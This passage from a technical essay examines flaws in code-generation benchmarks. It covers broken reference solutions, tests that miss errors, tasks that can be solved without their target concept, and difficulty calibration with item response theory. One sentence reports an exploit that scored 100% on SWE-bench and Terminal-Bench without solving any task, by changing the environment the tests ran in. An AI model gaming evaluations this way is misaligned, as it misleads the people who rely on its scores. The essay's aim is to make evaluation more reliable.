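        parsed_numbers.append(int(substring))
    except ValueError:
        continue
    finally:
        print(f'Processed substring: {substring.strip()}')
return parsed_numbers
```

For the input `4, x, 7`, the function correctly returns `[4, 7]`. The description also requires it to log the number 2, but the function never counts anything and instead prints three lines, one for each piece of text, including the `x` that it couldn't convert.

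This mistake may not affect any scores, because tests that compare only returned values would accept both the reference solution and a solution with the correct log. If a test also checked the printed output, the expected output would come from the faulty solution, and a model that followed the description would fail. The example also suggests that GPT-4o can miss a plain contradiction when judging tasks, since this task must have passed its check to enter the benchmark.

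The test printed with this task is the one from the discounted-prices task, with a list of products as input and `ProductB: 150` as the expected output. The mistake is probably only in the paper's figure. If the stored task had this test, the reference solution would call `split` on a list and crash, because the call is outside the `try` block, and the pipeline would have rejected the task. The mismatch is still a reason to check the stored tasks before relying on their scores.

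### A shared score on generator tasks

The results for generators suggest a more serious problem. Of the seven models that Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues tested, five had a pass@1 of 0.82 on the generator tasks and one had 0.83. One of these six was Mixtral, which scored 0.09 or less on eight of the eleven KUs. Such different models are unlikely to be equally good at generators.

A fixed set of broken tasks could produce this pattern. If there are 40 tasks on generators, the average number per KU, and no answer can pass seven of them, a model that solves the other 33 scores 0.825. For this explanation to hold, Mixtral would need to solve nearly all of those 33, so they would have to be very easy.

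This is an inference, because the paper doesn't report results for individual tasks. Seven sound but very hard tasks would produce the same ceiling, although the better models would probably solve some of them occasionally. The manual review doesn't rule out broken tasks, because a random sample of ten from 40 would miss all seven about 11% of the time. A list of which models passed which tasks would show whether they all failed the same ones, and someone could then read those tasks.

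The seventh model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, scored 0.00. Broken tasks are an unlikely explanation if the other models passed more than 80% of the same set. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 69% of HumanEval, so a systematic problem, such as the testing script failing to read its answers, seems at least as likely as a complete inability to use generators.

### More tests for the same solution

One way to make tests stricter is to add many more inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that has a language model write new inputs and then makes many small changes to them. It runs the reference solution on each input to get the expected output. The paper used EvalPlus to turn HumanEval into HumanEval+, which the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) describes as an 81-fold extension of the benchmark.

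Another survey, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), reports that the new tests lowered pass@k by up to 15% across 14 models. A version with 47 times fewer tests was similarly good at finding errors, so most of the extra tests were redundant, and the choice of inputs matters more than their number.

This method finds wrong answers, but it relies on the reference solution being right. In the date example, 500 new tests would all have expected outputs one day too low. They would reject the correct program 500 times instead of five, yet the task would look better tested. For any generated task, the designer has to establish that the reference solution is correct before adding tests based on it.

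### Reference solutions from real code

Using an existing function as the reference solution avoids having one model write both the solution and the tests. *CODE2BENCH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes its reference solutions from recent GitHub projects. It has 217 Python tasks that need no outside libraries, 194 that need them, and 249 Java tasks.

The tests are property-based, meaning that a program generates many inputs and checks that a general rule holds for all of them. Here, the rule is that a model's function must return the same result as the original function. The program reads the function's parameter types and builds suitable inputs, including unusual ones such as empty lists, zeros and very large numbers. Each task gets about 500 tests.

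The tests also have to run every branch of the original function. A branch is a path that a program can take at a decision. For example, an `if` statement has one branch for when its condition is true and another for when it is false. The researchers discard a task if its tests miss any branch. This removes tasks whose tests are too weak, but the remaining tests can still miss mistakes that occur only for certain values within a branch.

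In the Python tasks without outside libraries, an average of 6.94% of answers passed at least 98% of the tests but not all of them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that these answers would have passed smaller sets of tests. This is plausible because an answer that fails 2% of inputs would pass eight randomly chosen tests about 85% of the time, though people who write tests by hand usually include some unusual cases on purpose. For Claude Sonnet 4, such answers made up 8.76% of the total, and counting them as correct would have raised its score from 40.1% to about 49%.

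Some of these near misses may come from flaws in the tasks. GPT-4o writes each description from the function's header and existing documentation, and it may leave out how the original handles unusual inputs. Suppose the original returns −1 for an empty list, but the description doesn't mention empty lists. A solution that returns `None` is reasonable but will fail a few tests out of 500. Zhang, Liu and colleagues call the original function a "perfect test oracle", but comparing outputs with it only shows whether a solution behaves like the original. Their figures don't separate these failures from real mistakes.

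The branch requirement also makes it harder to cover some of the concepts that HumanEval and MBPP lack. It tends to exclude functions with complicated error handling for outside systems, because generated inputs can't easily make a network connection fail or a disk run out of space. Zhang, Liu and colleagues accept losing these functions in return for stricter tests. A designer filling gaps in exception handling, files or networking would need to simulate such failures instead of discarding the functions.

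### Tests written without the solution

A second model can also write tests from the description alone. In the date example, a model that reads the description correctly would write a test with an expected output of 3, but the reference solution would return 2. The disagreement doesn't show whether the test or the solution is wrong, but a person can then check that case.

Keeping the solution hidden probably matters. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) reports a small pilot in which Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed three pieces of work, then checked its own 15 findings in a separate step. It confirmed all 15, including some that Song considered borderline. This is weak evidence because the pilot covered only three pieces of work and one model. But the judge in the KU pipeline also starts from a proposed answer, and it might find reasons to accept it.

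*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) studies how well agents can write verifiers, programs that decide whether an attempt at a task succeeded. The agent sees the task and its starting files but no reference solution, official tests or attempts. Veritas adds instructions about which evidence the verifier will receive, a library of rules for certain fields, and nine principles for writing verifiers. One principle is to make each check as loose as possible while still separating correct answers from wrong ones. For example, a verifier should usually check the type of an error rather than its exact message.

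The researchers compared the verifiers' decisions with those of the official tests, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of attempts on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each passes half of the attempts, chance agreement is 50%, so agreement of 86% gives a kappa of 0.72. Veritas had a kappa of 0.72 on 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with missing decisions counted as errors. On 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which require much more complicated setups, its kappa was 0.465.

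The verifiers' most common mistake was rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. If the same rate held for the 440 KU tasks, people would have to investigate about 240 false alarms. The real number would probably be much lower, because short functions should be far easier to test. Even so, a designer can't safely discard every task that fails a second set of tests.

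The SWE-bench result may overstate performance in real use, because a model's wrong answer can be much harder to recognise than an empty change. The attempts tested were the reference fix, an empty change, and the reference fix with one of its added lines removed.

Before using official decisions for this comparison, Zhang, Bai and colleagues checked the official tests themselves. Different benchmarks went through different combinations of these checks:

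- The tests accept the reference solution.
- They accept some attempts and reject others.
- Removing one of the tests allows at least one wrong attempt to pass.
- A person examines every result that differs from the expected one.
- Three repeated runs give the same result.

Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues describe only the first of these for the KU tasks. The others would be easy to add and would catch faults that the reference solution can't reveal. For instance, a function that returns nothing should fail the tests, as should a copy of the solution with an important line missing. Repeated runs would be especially useful for concurrency tasks, where a program can pass once and fail the next time because its threads finish in a different order.

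Good tests also need protection from the code they check. Zhang, Bai and colleagues describe an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. It worked because the tests ran in an environment that the agent or its code could change.

### Tasks that stronger models fail

Once several models have attempted a benchmark, their results can help locate faulty tasks. Stronger models should generally pass a given task more often than weaker ones. The date example could reverse this pattern, because a strong model would follow the description and fail, while a weak one might make the same mistake as the reference solution and pass.

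*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) measures this with item discrimination, the correlation between models' results on one question and their total scores on all the others. In MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, one question had a discrimination of 0.84, so success on it closely followed overall ability. Two other questions had near-zero or negative discrimination, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them.

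A low value can have several causes. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists two possibilities, a wrong answer key and a question that requires some unrelated skill. A sound task on an unusual concept could also have low discrimination if the models that know the concept aren't the best ones overall. This is a particular risk when there are few new tasks and the original benchmark supplies most of the total score.

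Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, test for reversals more directly. They rank six models by their performance on a benchmark and collect 20 answers to each question from every model. They then find the closest set of success rates that never falls as the models get stronger, and measure how badly it fits:

D = 2T Σᵢ KL(cᵢ ‖ c̃ᵢ)

T is the number of answers per model, cᵢ is model i's actual success rate, and c̃ᵢ is its rate in the fitted set. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier to compare mixes of concepts, but here it compares proportions of right and wrong answers, using natural logarithms. If three models, ordered from weakest to strongest, get 4, 10 and 16 answers right out of 20, the rates never fall, so D is 0. If they instead get 16, 10 and 4 right, the closest fit is 10 for every model, and D is about 15.4. A question needs review if its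 D is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

The share of flagged questions ranged from 3.79% to 57.59%, depending on the benchmark and the models. The method allows up to 5% of sound questions to be flagged by chance, so the lowest figure could occur even if no questions were faulty. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share was 3.79% with one family of models and 28.13% with a mixed group. Hu and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to inspect a question, not as proof that it is faulty. They didn't test any code benchmarks.

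*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared several statistical signals with experts' judgements on nine benchmarks and found that no single method caught every invalid question. It also notes that tests for people often have thousands of participants from varied backgrounds, while AI benchmarks usually have fewer than 100 models, many of them trained in similar ways. The KU study had seven models, so a correlation has to be above about 0.75 or below about -0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

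These statistics also miss tasks that every model fails. The results on such a task don't vary, so there is no correlation to measure, and no stronger model does worse than a weaker one. If seven generator tasks really are broken for every model, neither method would flag them. A list of the tasks that no model solved would include them, and people could read a list that short in an afternoon. Tests that accept wrong answers are harder to find this way because the wrong answers are counted as successes. To find those tests, someone has to read answers that passed or run them on new inputs.

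## Checking that solving the task requires the concept

The concurrency task described earlier, doubling every number in a list and adding up the results with a pool of threads, passed every automatic check in the KU pipeline. Yet a model can solve it without knowing anything about concurrency. This answer also returns the expected 12 for the input [1, 2, 3]:

```python
def async_data_processing(data):
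    return 2 * sum(data)
```

No test that compares only returned values can distinguish the two programs, because for any list of integers, doubling every number and then adding gives the same result as adding first and then doubling.

### Present, named or necessary

The KU study counts coverage in the reference solutions, but an evaluated model writes its own answer. A concept can therefore belong to a task in three different senses:

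- It is present if the reference solution uses it.
- It is named if the description tells the solver to use it.
- It is necessary if every answer that passes the tests uses it.

Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues told the author model to write tasks that require the target KU, but the KU detector only checked that the reference solution contained it. This establishes presence. A single passing answer without the concept is enough to disprove necessity, and it is easy to write one for each of the three tasks they publish:

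| Target KU | What the description names | An answer without the KU |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrency | `ThreadPoolExecutor` | Return twice the sum |
| Object-oriented programming | Two classes, `Product` and `ProductDiscountValidator` | Filter and format the products in one list comprehension |
| Exception handling | A `try` block and a `finally` block | Use a text pattern to find the integers before converting them |

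The pipeline's rules make such shortcuts likely. Inputs must be basic data types and the output must be a number. A programmer can write any computable function of that kind with variables, loops and conditions. Classes, closures and decorators help organise a program, but it can return the same number without them. The main exceptions are functions that need something outside the program, such as a file or a server.

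The useful check is whether a competent solver could plausibly pass the tests without using the concept. No finite set of tests can strictly require a concept, since a program could pass by looking up each tested input in a table of outputs.

### Inspecting the submitted answer

One remedy is to check the code that the evaluated model writes, as *DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) does for data science problems. Some of these problems call for vectorised code, which operates on a whole array at once. A loop over the elements is slower but gives the same result, so it passes output tests. *DS-1000* therefore requires or bans particular functions or keywords, such as `for`, in 19.4% of its 1,000 problems.

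They reviewed 2,800 answers from a version of Codex by hand to see how well the tests and these rules worked together. Of the answers the system accepted, 1.8% were wrong, and of those it rejected, 0.5% were right. This accuracy took a lot of work, since somebody had to write the rules for each problem individually. Five of the researchers spent about 1,200 hours building the benchmark.

Python's parser makes it easy to check for concepts with their own syntax, such as classes and generators. Concurrency is harder to check because the designer has to list every acceptable tool, and an answer can mention a tool without using it. If a model adds a line that creates a `ThreadPoolExecutor` above `return 2 * sum(data)`, a search for that name succeeds even though no thread starts. *Can Large Language Models Write Parallel Code?* (2024) used such text searches to reject sequential programs when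 the prompt called for parallel ones.

Monitoring the program while it runs is more reliable. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, gave 23 models 115 concurrency problems in Java and ran the answers in Java Pathfinder, a tool that explores the different orders in which threads can take turns. They also counted the threads and found that 23 of the 2,645 first attempts ran in a single thread. A search for concurrency-related names would have accepted one of these programs, which kept track of vehicles with `ConcurrentHashMap`, a data structure designed for several threads to share, but never started a second thread.

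The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of threads and loop iterations, so Huang and colleagues had to limit both in each problem. They also left out problems involving databases or user interfaces. A thread count doesn't show that the threads do anything useful. CONCUR accepts a program if it compiles and the tool reports no errors, without comparing its output with an expected result. When the researchers read 115 accepted programs, they found nine that were wrong, including two whose threads didn't interact as the task required.

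### Testing behaviour that depends on the concept

Designers can sometimes avoid inspecting code by testing for something that an answer can't do without the concept. A concurrency task could test speed. Suppose the task supplies a function that waits 0.2 seconds before returning a number, as a slow server might. Ten calls in a row take two seconds, but ten threads can make the calls in little more than 0.2 seconds. A time limit of one second would therefore reject a sequential answer.

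A timing test wouldn't work for the doubling task. Starting threads takes longer than doubling a few numbers, so the one-line answer would be faster. Timing results also depend on the machine. *Can Large Language Models Write Parallel Code?* measures how much faster each program runs than a handwritten sequential version, and warns that comparisons between models are fair only on the same hardware.

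For generators, the test can use lazy evaluation, which means producing values only when something asks for them. Suppose a function called `squares` has to square the numbers it receives:

```python
from itertools import count

result = squares(count())    # 0, 1, 2, ... without end
assert [next(result) for _ in range(3)] == [0, 1, 4]
```

With an endless sequence, an answer that first builds a complete list never finishes. A generator passes, but so does Python's built-in `map` function, which is also lazy. Cleanup after an error can be tested similarly. The test can supply an object that records whether the program closed it, cause an error while the object is in use, and then check the record. Both a `with` statement and a `finally` block pass.

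These tests show that a model can produce the behaviour, but several constructs may produce it. Knowing that a model can produce the behaviour is often more useful than knowing that it can use a particular construct, but the designer should then report coverage of "cleanup after errors" rather than "context managers". Decorators and closures are especially hard to test this way, since an ordinary function or class can usually reproduce their visible behaviour.

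The description also has to mention the behaviour being tested. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks and adds tests to them, requires every new test to be "justified entirely by the instruction or stable public behavior". If the description of `squares` doesn't mention that the input may be endless, returning a list is a reasonable answer that the test shouldn't reject.

### Looking for answers without the concept

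A designer can also forbid the concept and ask a strong model to solve the task without it. *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (2024) uses a similar procedure to measure creativity. A language model lists the techniques in an answer, and the researchers then ban them and request another answer. *CreativityPrism* (2025) explains that part of the scoring checks whether an answer passes all the tests and respects the bans.

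To check necessity, the designer would start from the reference solution and ban only the target concept. If the solver still passes, the concept isn't necessary. For the concurrency task, a capable model would probably find the one-line answer immediately.

Failure is much harder to interpret. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds bans one at a time and typically gives the solver three attempts to meet each new set of bans, with feedback from the tests and from a language model that checks whether the solver obeyed them. If every attempt fails, it treats the bans as too strict, or impossible for that model to satisfy, and stops. A designer checking whether a task requires the concept would need to know which of these is true, because a stronger solver might still solve the task without the concept.

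The more attempts fail without the concept, the stronger the evidence that the task requires it. If each independent attempt has a probability p of finding a passing answer without the concept, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.2, three attempts all fail about half the time, while 20 attempts all fail about 1% of the time. Making 20 attempts at each of 440 tasks produces 8,800 answers and requires checking that each passing answer obeyed the ban on the concept.

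The designer can also run the KU detector on the evaluated models' passing answers, which needs no extra attempts, and report the share that contain the target KU. If only 10% of the passing answers to the concurrency tasks use concurrency, those tasks mostly measure something else. A share of 100% is weaker evidence that the tasks require concurrency, because the models may have used it only because the description named it. The detector's mistakes would also affect the share.

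### Tasks built around a single API

A single API (one library function or class) is easier to check for than a broad concept like concurrency. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks around APIs that were mostly new or changed since December 2023. For its main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it has 1,670 tasks on 856 APIs from 20 Python libraries. The model must fill in missing lines of code, given some of the surrounding code and a description that never names the API.

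The researchers kept a task only if it met three conditions:

- The reference solution passes.
- The evaluated model fails three times without information about the API.
- GPT-5-mini passes at least once in three attempts when it has that information, which includes the API's name, parameters, source code and examples of its use.

During each run, a monitor records calls to the target API and compares them with the calls in the reference solution. An answer that never calls the API fails, even if it solves the task another way.

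Liu and colleagues also replaced the API with a dummy that returned zeros or nothing, and discarded any check of the API's behaviour that still passed. For the concurrency task, a designer could similarly swap the thread pool for a dummy that runs the jobs one at a time. The reference solution would still return 12, so the test doesn't depend on concurrency.

The main results show how much Qwen2.5-Coder-7B benefits from different kinds of information:

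| Information about the API | pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| Name | 20.4 |
| Name and parameters | 43.0 |
| Examples of use | 67.2 |
| Everything | 71.4 |

The rise from 0.8% to 71.4% exaggerates how much the model needs the API to solve the problems, because the researchers chose tasks that it failed without the information and the monitor rejects substitutes for the API even when they work. On a subset of 348 tasks, the model wrote its own replacement for the API in 78.2% of its answers when it lacked the information and 6.9% when it had all of it. Some of those replacements may have worked.

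The rise from 20.4% to 71.4% is better evidence that knowledge of the API matters, because the model has the API's name in both cases and the extra 51 points come from information about how to use it. Some of this gain could come from selecting tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved using the same examples. But when Liu and colleagues substituted new examples on 1,617 of the tasks, the score with full information fell only from 70.9% to 65.5%.

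These checks verify that the model used the API but, unlike ordinary output tests, don't compare the program's final output with the reference. For about 13% of the tasks that reached the last round of screening, they couldn't compare return values or arguments either, so they confirmed little more than that the program had used the API. A passing answer therefore shows that the model can use the API, but the rest of the program may be wrong.

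### When a solver avoids the concept

A good programmer asked to double three numbers and add them up would write `2 * sum(data)`. Threads would make the program longer and slower, so rejecting the short answer seems to penalise good judgement. More generally, a solution that avoids a concept still solves the problem, which is usually what users want.

This is a good argument for counting the answer as a pass when the score is meant to show how many tasks a model can solve, but it doesn't support the claim that the model knows the concept. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 concurrency tasks, but 25 of its passing answers use no concurrency. It has solved 60% of the tasks and written working concurrent code for 35%. A benchmark can report both percentages. The 25 answers without concurrency don't show whether the model could have written working concurrent code for those tasks.

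Naming the construct in the description makes it fairer to reject answers that avoid it, but it also makes the task partly a test of following instructions. A model may fail because it can't use a thread pool or because it didn't follow the instruction to use one. Of the 23 single-threaded programs in CONCUR, Huang and colleagues judged that 19 were designed for several threads to access. The models that wrote those 19 seem to have had some ability to write concurrent code but didn't follow the instruction to run multiple threads.

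Naming the required construct also reveals part of what the task could measure, which is whether the model can choose the construct itself. In NovelAPIBench, the model failed to select the right API on 83.1% of tasks, and on 41.9% when given only the API's name. NovelAPIBench avoids this problem by leaving out the name while still requiring the construct, but this approach can reject good alternatives that the description allows.

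Designers could write two versions of a task. One would tell the model to use a thread pool and check that the answer does, which measures whether the model can use the construct. The other would ask for ten slow requests to finish within one second, which measures whether the model recognises that it needs concurrency.

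## Separating missing concepts from higher difficulty

A model may score lower on an augmented benchmark because it is weak at the added concepts or because the new tasks are harder for other reasons. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues changed both the concepts and the difficulty at once by adding medium-to-hard tasks to two benchmarks of mostly easy ones.

The five postgraduates who labelled concepts for Yadav and colleagues also rated every task as easy, medium or hard. By majority vote, 84.8% of HumanEval's tasks were easy, 14.6% were medium and one task (0.6%) was hard. In the MBPP sample, 89.6% were easy, 10.4% were medium and none was hard. Adding medium to hard tasks to either benchmark would probably lower scores even if all the new tasks were about arithmetic and lists.

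PythonSaga has the same problem, since 40% of its tasks are hard and only 20% are easy. The results by concept level suggest that the new concepts aren't the main reason for GPT-4's low pass@1 of 12.4%. With 20 attempts at each task, GPT-4 solved 42.3% of the tasks on basic concepts, 46.6% on intermediate concepts and 32.8% on advanced concepts. Even on basic concepts, it did far worse than on HumanEval, where about 78% of the tasks are on basic concepts. In Xia and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 solved about 85% of HumanEval on the first attempt.

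None of the 16 models solved any PythonSaga task in six of the concepts. The six include concurrency and context managers, which HumanEval lacks, but also basic data structures, one of HumanEval's five most common concepts. Faulty tests could also explain some of these zero scores. In one task that Yadav and colleagues print in full, a function reports whether a number of toys can be shared equally. For two toys, the test expects "No, it is possible", but the reference solution returns "No, it is not possible". If the stored test has the same error, every correct answer fails.

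### Ratings and failure rates

People can rate a task's difficulty before any model attempts it, but their ratings depend on who they are and what they compare the task with. PythonSaga's difficulty labels come from the coding sites that supplied its problems, whereas students rated HumanEval and MBPP. The students might have rated many of the sites' medium problems as easy. Nobody rated all three benchmarks on one scale, so the percentages of hard tasks in HumanEval (0.6%) and PythonSaga (40%) aren't directly comparable.

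The students also disagreed with each other. All five gave the same rating to 39% of HumanEval's tasks and 40.2% of MBPP's, which Yadav and colleagues call significant consensus. But if five people each rated a random 83% of the tasks easy, they would all rate the same task easy about 39% of the time (0.83⁵) by chance. The finding that most of the tasks are easy is probably reliable, but the rating of any one task is much less so.

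A task's difficulty rating can also depend on the concepts it uses. *CodeEval* sorts its 602 handwritten tasks into beginner, intermediate and advanced levels by the conceptual complexity of the Python constructs they need. GPT-4.1 scored 93.8%, 94.7% and 82.8% on the three levels. Across 15 models, scores averaged 60% to 70% on concurrency and more than 95% on primitive data types such as strings and integers. If tasks are rated advanced because they use threads, the levels can't be used to separate the effect of threads on the concurrency scores from the effect of other difficulties in those tasks.

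Measuring a task's failure rate, the share of attempts that fail, does not require judging what makes the task hard, but the rate depends on which models made the attempts. A task that small models fail 60% of the time may be easier than one that the strongest models fail 30% of the time.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, every language model has an ability θ and every task has a difficulty b. The probability that the language model passes the task is

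P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of passing is 50%. Each extra point of ability, called a logit, multiplies the odds of passing by e, or about 2.7. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects this probability, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

A language model with an ability of 1 passes tasks of difficulty 0 with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, and tasks of difficulty 1 with a probability of 0.50. If a benchmark has 164 tasks of difficulty 0 and a designer adds 440 tasks of difficulty 1, the model's average becomes

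(164 × 0.73 + 440 × 0.50) / 604 ≈ 0.56

That is a relative drop of 23%, even though the model has no conceptual weakness. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues report drops of 12.54% to 44.82%, so a one-logit rise in difficulty could by itself produce a drop within that range.

More attempts at the new tasks wouldn't show whether they are harder or the model lacks a concept. A 50% pass rate fits a model with ability 1 on tasks of difficulty 1. It fits equally well if the tasks have difficulty 0 and the model's ability falls to 0 on tasks that involve threads. Ability minus difficulty is zero in both cases, so the formula predicts the same pass rate. To tell the two apart, researchers need to compare these results with results on other tasks.

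When the same models attempt every task the same number of times, one-parameter IRT ranks the tasks in the same order as their failure rates, so it is no better than counting failures for ranking them. Its advantages are that it can compare tasks attempted by different models and predict how another model should do on them.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* applies the one-parameter version to 25 benchmarks, including HumanEval and MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. For these two, 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters made four attempts at each task. The difficulty estimates were fairly stable when any one model was left out, correlating with the originals at about 0.91 or higher on every benchmark that used these 12 models.

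A single ability score per model describes coding results less well than mathematics results. In task-by-task comparisons between pairs of models, the stronger model did worse than the weaker one 16.5% of the time on HumanEval and 22.6% on MBPP+, but only 4.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. Chance probably explains part of the difference, since the models had 32 attempts at each AIME problem, which makes those results less noisy. Some of the rest may come from models being better at some kinds of coding task than others, which a single score can't represent.

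This matters for rankings. According to the one-parameter formula, a stronger model is ahead at every level of difficulty, so adding harder tasks never changes the order. Real models can be equally good at easy tasks and differ only on hard ones, or even swap places. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* proves a limit on how much a different mix of difficulties can change the gap between two models:

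change in gap ≤ L × W

W is the average distance that tasks would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn one mix into the other, and L is the most that the gap between the models can change per unit of difficulty. With difficulties rescaled to run from 0 to 1, W between HumanEval and an even spread of difficulties is 0.148. If L is 0.5, the gap could change by up to 7.4 percentage points. Two models closer than that on HumanEval could therefore swap ranks on a benchmark with evenly spread difficulties, even if it covered no new concepts.

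### Placing new tasks on the old scale

Researchers can measure how much harder the new tasks are by using the original tasks, whose difficulty is known, as anchors. The same models attempt both sets. Researchers estimate each model's ability from its results on the anchors, then hold that ability fixed while they estimate the difficulty of each new task.

For example, three models might have abilities of −1, 0 and 1 on HumanEval's scale. Each attempts a new task 100 times, and they pass 12, 27 and 50 times. The formula predicts almost exactly these numbers for a difficulty of 1, so the task is one logit harder than a HumanEval task of difficulty 0.

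*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses anchors in a system called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. The system covers refusing harmful requests, avoiding needless refusals, following instructions with constraints, and resisting pressure from users to change a correct answer. None of these is programming, but instruction following is the closest because a program can check whether an answer obeys constraints such as a word limit.

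The system builds each instruction-following item by adding constraints to a writing request. Nine reference models attempt every item 40 times. The researchers keep an item only if at least one model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time, because an item's difficulty is hard to estimate precisely when every model almost always passes or almost always fails it. They then fit the one-parameter formula to the 183 remaining items and freeze the difficulties.

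To evaluate a new model, the system only has to estimate its ability. At each step, it picks the item whose outcome is hardest to predict from the current estimate. If the model turns out to be stronger or weaker than all nine reference models, a search algorithm composes new items that the model passes about half the time. The reference models also attempt the new items, which places the new items on the existing scale.

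Wang and colleagues tested the scale by removing each reference model in turn. In instruction following, the median shift in an item's difficulty was 0.12 logits, but 5% of the shifts were larger than 0.52. A shift of 0.52 would lower a predicted pass rate from 50% to about 37%. The estimated ability of the removed model never changed by more than 0.045 logits. The method therefore seems much more reliable for an average over many items than for a single item, and a designer comparing the difficulty of two sets of tasks needs the average.

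Extending the scale is riskier. Falcon-H1R-7B, a model not used to build the scale, was slightly too strong for the instruction-following range. Its estimated ability was 1.38 on the original anchors and rose to 1.76 after the system added 49 new items. The reported standard error of 0.03 is far smaller than this change because it was calculated as if the items' difficulties were known exactly.

HumanEval's 164 tasks could serve as anchors for the 440 KU tasks, but today's leading models would be poor reference models because they pass nearly all of HumanEval. On tasks of difficulty 0, a model with an ability of 4 passes 98% and one with an ability of 5 passes 99%, a difference of about two tasks in 164. Designers would need to include weaker models that fail a sizable share of HumanEval's tasks.

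They would also need to look beyond the difficulty estimate. With the models' abilities fixed, the best estimate is the difficulty at which the predicted total number of passes equals the actual total. The three models in the example passed 89 times. If the strongest had passed 89 times and the other two never, the estimate would still be about 1, although the formula predicts 12, 27 and 50 passes at that difficulty. This could mean that only the strongest model knows the concept. But if all the models are weak at the concept, their results can fit the formula perfectly and the task will just look hard.

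### Writing tasks at a chosen difficulty

With a common scale, a designer can try to write new tasks that are as difficult as the old ones. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* introduces BenchFill, an algorithm with the related purpose of adding tasks at difficulties where a benchmark has none. On the paper's scale from 0 (the easiest task) to 1 (the hardest), HumanEval's largest gap is 0.165 long, and its five largest gaps add up to 0.423. For MBPP+, which has more than twice as many tasks, the figures are 0.049 and 0.214. A model that improved only on tasks within HumanEval's largest gap could show no change in its score, even over repeated runs.

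BenchFill works as follows:

1. It finds the largest empty stretch and aims for the middle. If the tasks on either side have difficulties of 0.50 and 0.60, the target is 0.55.
2. It selects the four tasks closest to the target.
3. A language model, MiniMax-M2.7, rewrites each of these into four new versions. It also sees up to 16 nearby tasks with their difficulties.
4. GPT-5.4 checks whether the answer to each new version is correct.
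5. Models of known ability attempt the new versions, and their results give each version a difficulty, as in the anchor method.
6. The valid versions join the pool, and the process repeats from the second step for up to eight rounds.

Each round can start from versions written in the previous one, so the search tends to move towards the target difficulty. At the end, BenchFill proposes the version closest to that target, and a person reviews it.

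The researchers filled the three largest empty stretches in each of eight benchmarks. This reduced the combined length of the three longest stretches by 32.7% on average, close to the 35.1% possible with perfectly placed tasks. A simpler method with the same budget reduced it by 17.5%. The estimated difficulty of the chosen tasks differed from the target by only 0.005 on average, but the true differences are probably larger. BenchFill picks the version with the estimated difficulty closest to the target from up to 128 versions, which favours versions whose estimation errors happen to bring them close to it.

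None of the eight was a code benchmark. The study measured the gaps in HumanEval and MBPP+ but didn't fill them. Coding tasks would probably be harder to rewrite, because every version needs a new reference solution and new tests, and a faulty test would make the task look more difficult than it is.

BenchFill would also need changes before it could help with missing concepts, because rewriting HumanEval's tasks would mostly preserve their concepts. A designer could instead start with a generated task about threads and rewrite it until it was as difficult as a typical HumanEval task. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* recommends an even spread of difficulties when designers have no reason to prefer another. To isolate the effect of new concepts, however, a designer should give the new tasks the same spread of difficulties as the old ones, even if that spread is uneven.

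Getting the difficulty right is hard for an agent that writes one task at a time. *AutoDataBench* tested how well five agents could write training tasks for one model, deepseek-v4-pro. The 24 original tasks covered software, scientific computing and business work. For each one, an agent received the task and records of six attempts by the model, and had 45 minutes to write a new task that exercised the same behaviours. One such behaviour was choosing between two conflicting sources by comparing their dates, without checking either one for a statement that it replaces the other.

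The target model then attempted the new task six times. The difficulty was acceptable if the model passed one to four times, a pass rate between 0.125 and 0.75. Tasks outside this range are little use for training because the model solves them nearly always or never. Another model, Claude Opus 5, checked for defects such as copying the original task and judged which of the behaviours the new task had provoked.

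Depending on the agent, only 14.6% to 25.0% of the tasks fell within the range. Chance can't explain much of the shortfall, since a task with a true pass rate of 50% would land in the range seven times out of eight. The tasks that passed all the checks earned an average of 70% to 97% of the marks for covering the target behaviours. But covering about 60% of the behaviours was enough for full marks, and each average is based on only five to ten tasks. Even so, the agents seem to have been much better at targeting a behaviour than at controlling a task's difficulty.

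The agent deepseek-v4-pro, writing tasks for itself, had the most tasks in the range, with 12, but seven of them failed the other checks. *AutoDataBench* notes that the easiest way to match the original's pass rate is to stay close to the original task. Designers who augment a benchmark face the same temptation. A HumanEval exercise with a thread added will probably be about as difficult as before, but solving it probably won't require the thread.

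These results are for long training tasks, and the difficulty of short functions may be easier to control. Designers can also write more tasks than they need and discard those of the wrong difficulty. If a fifth were usable, producing 440 tasks would require about 2,200 drafts.

### When the concept itself is hard

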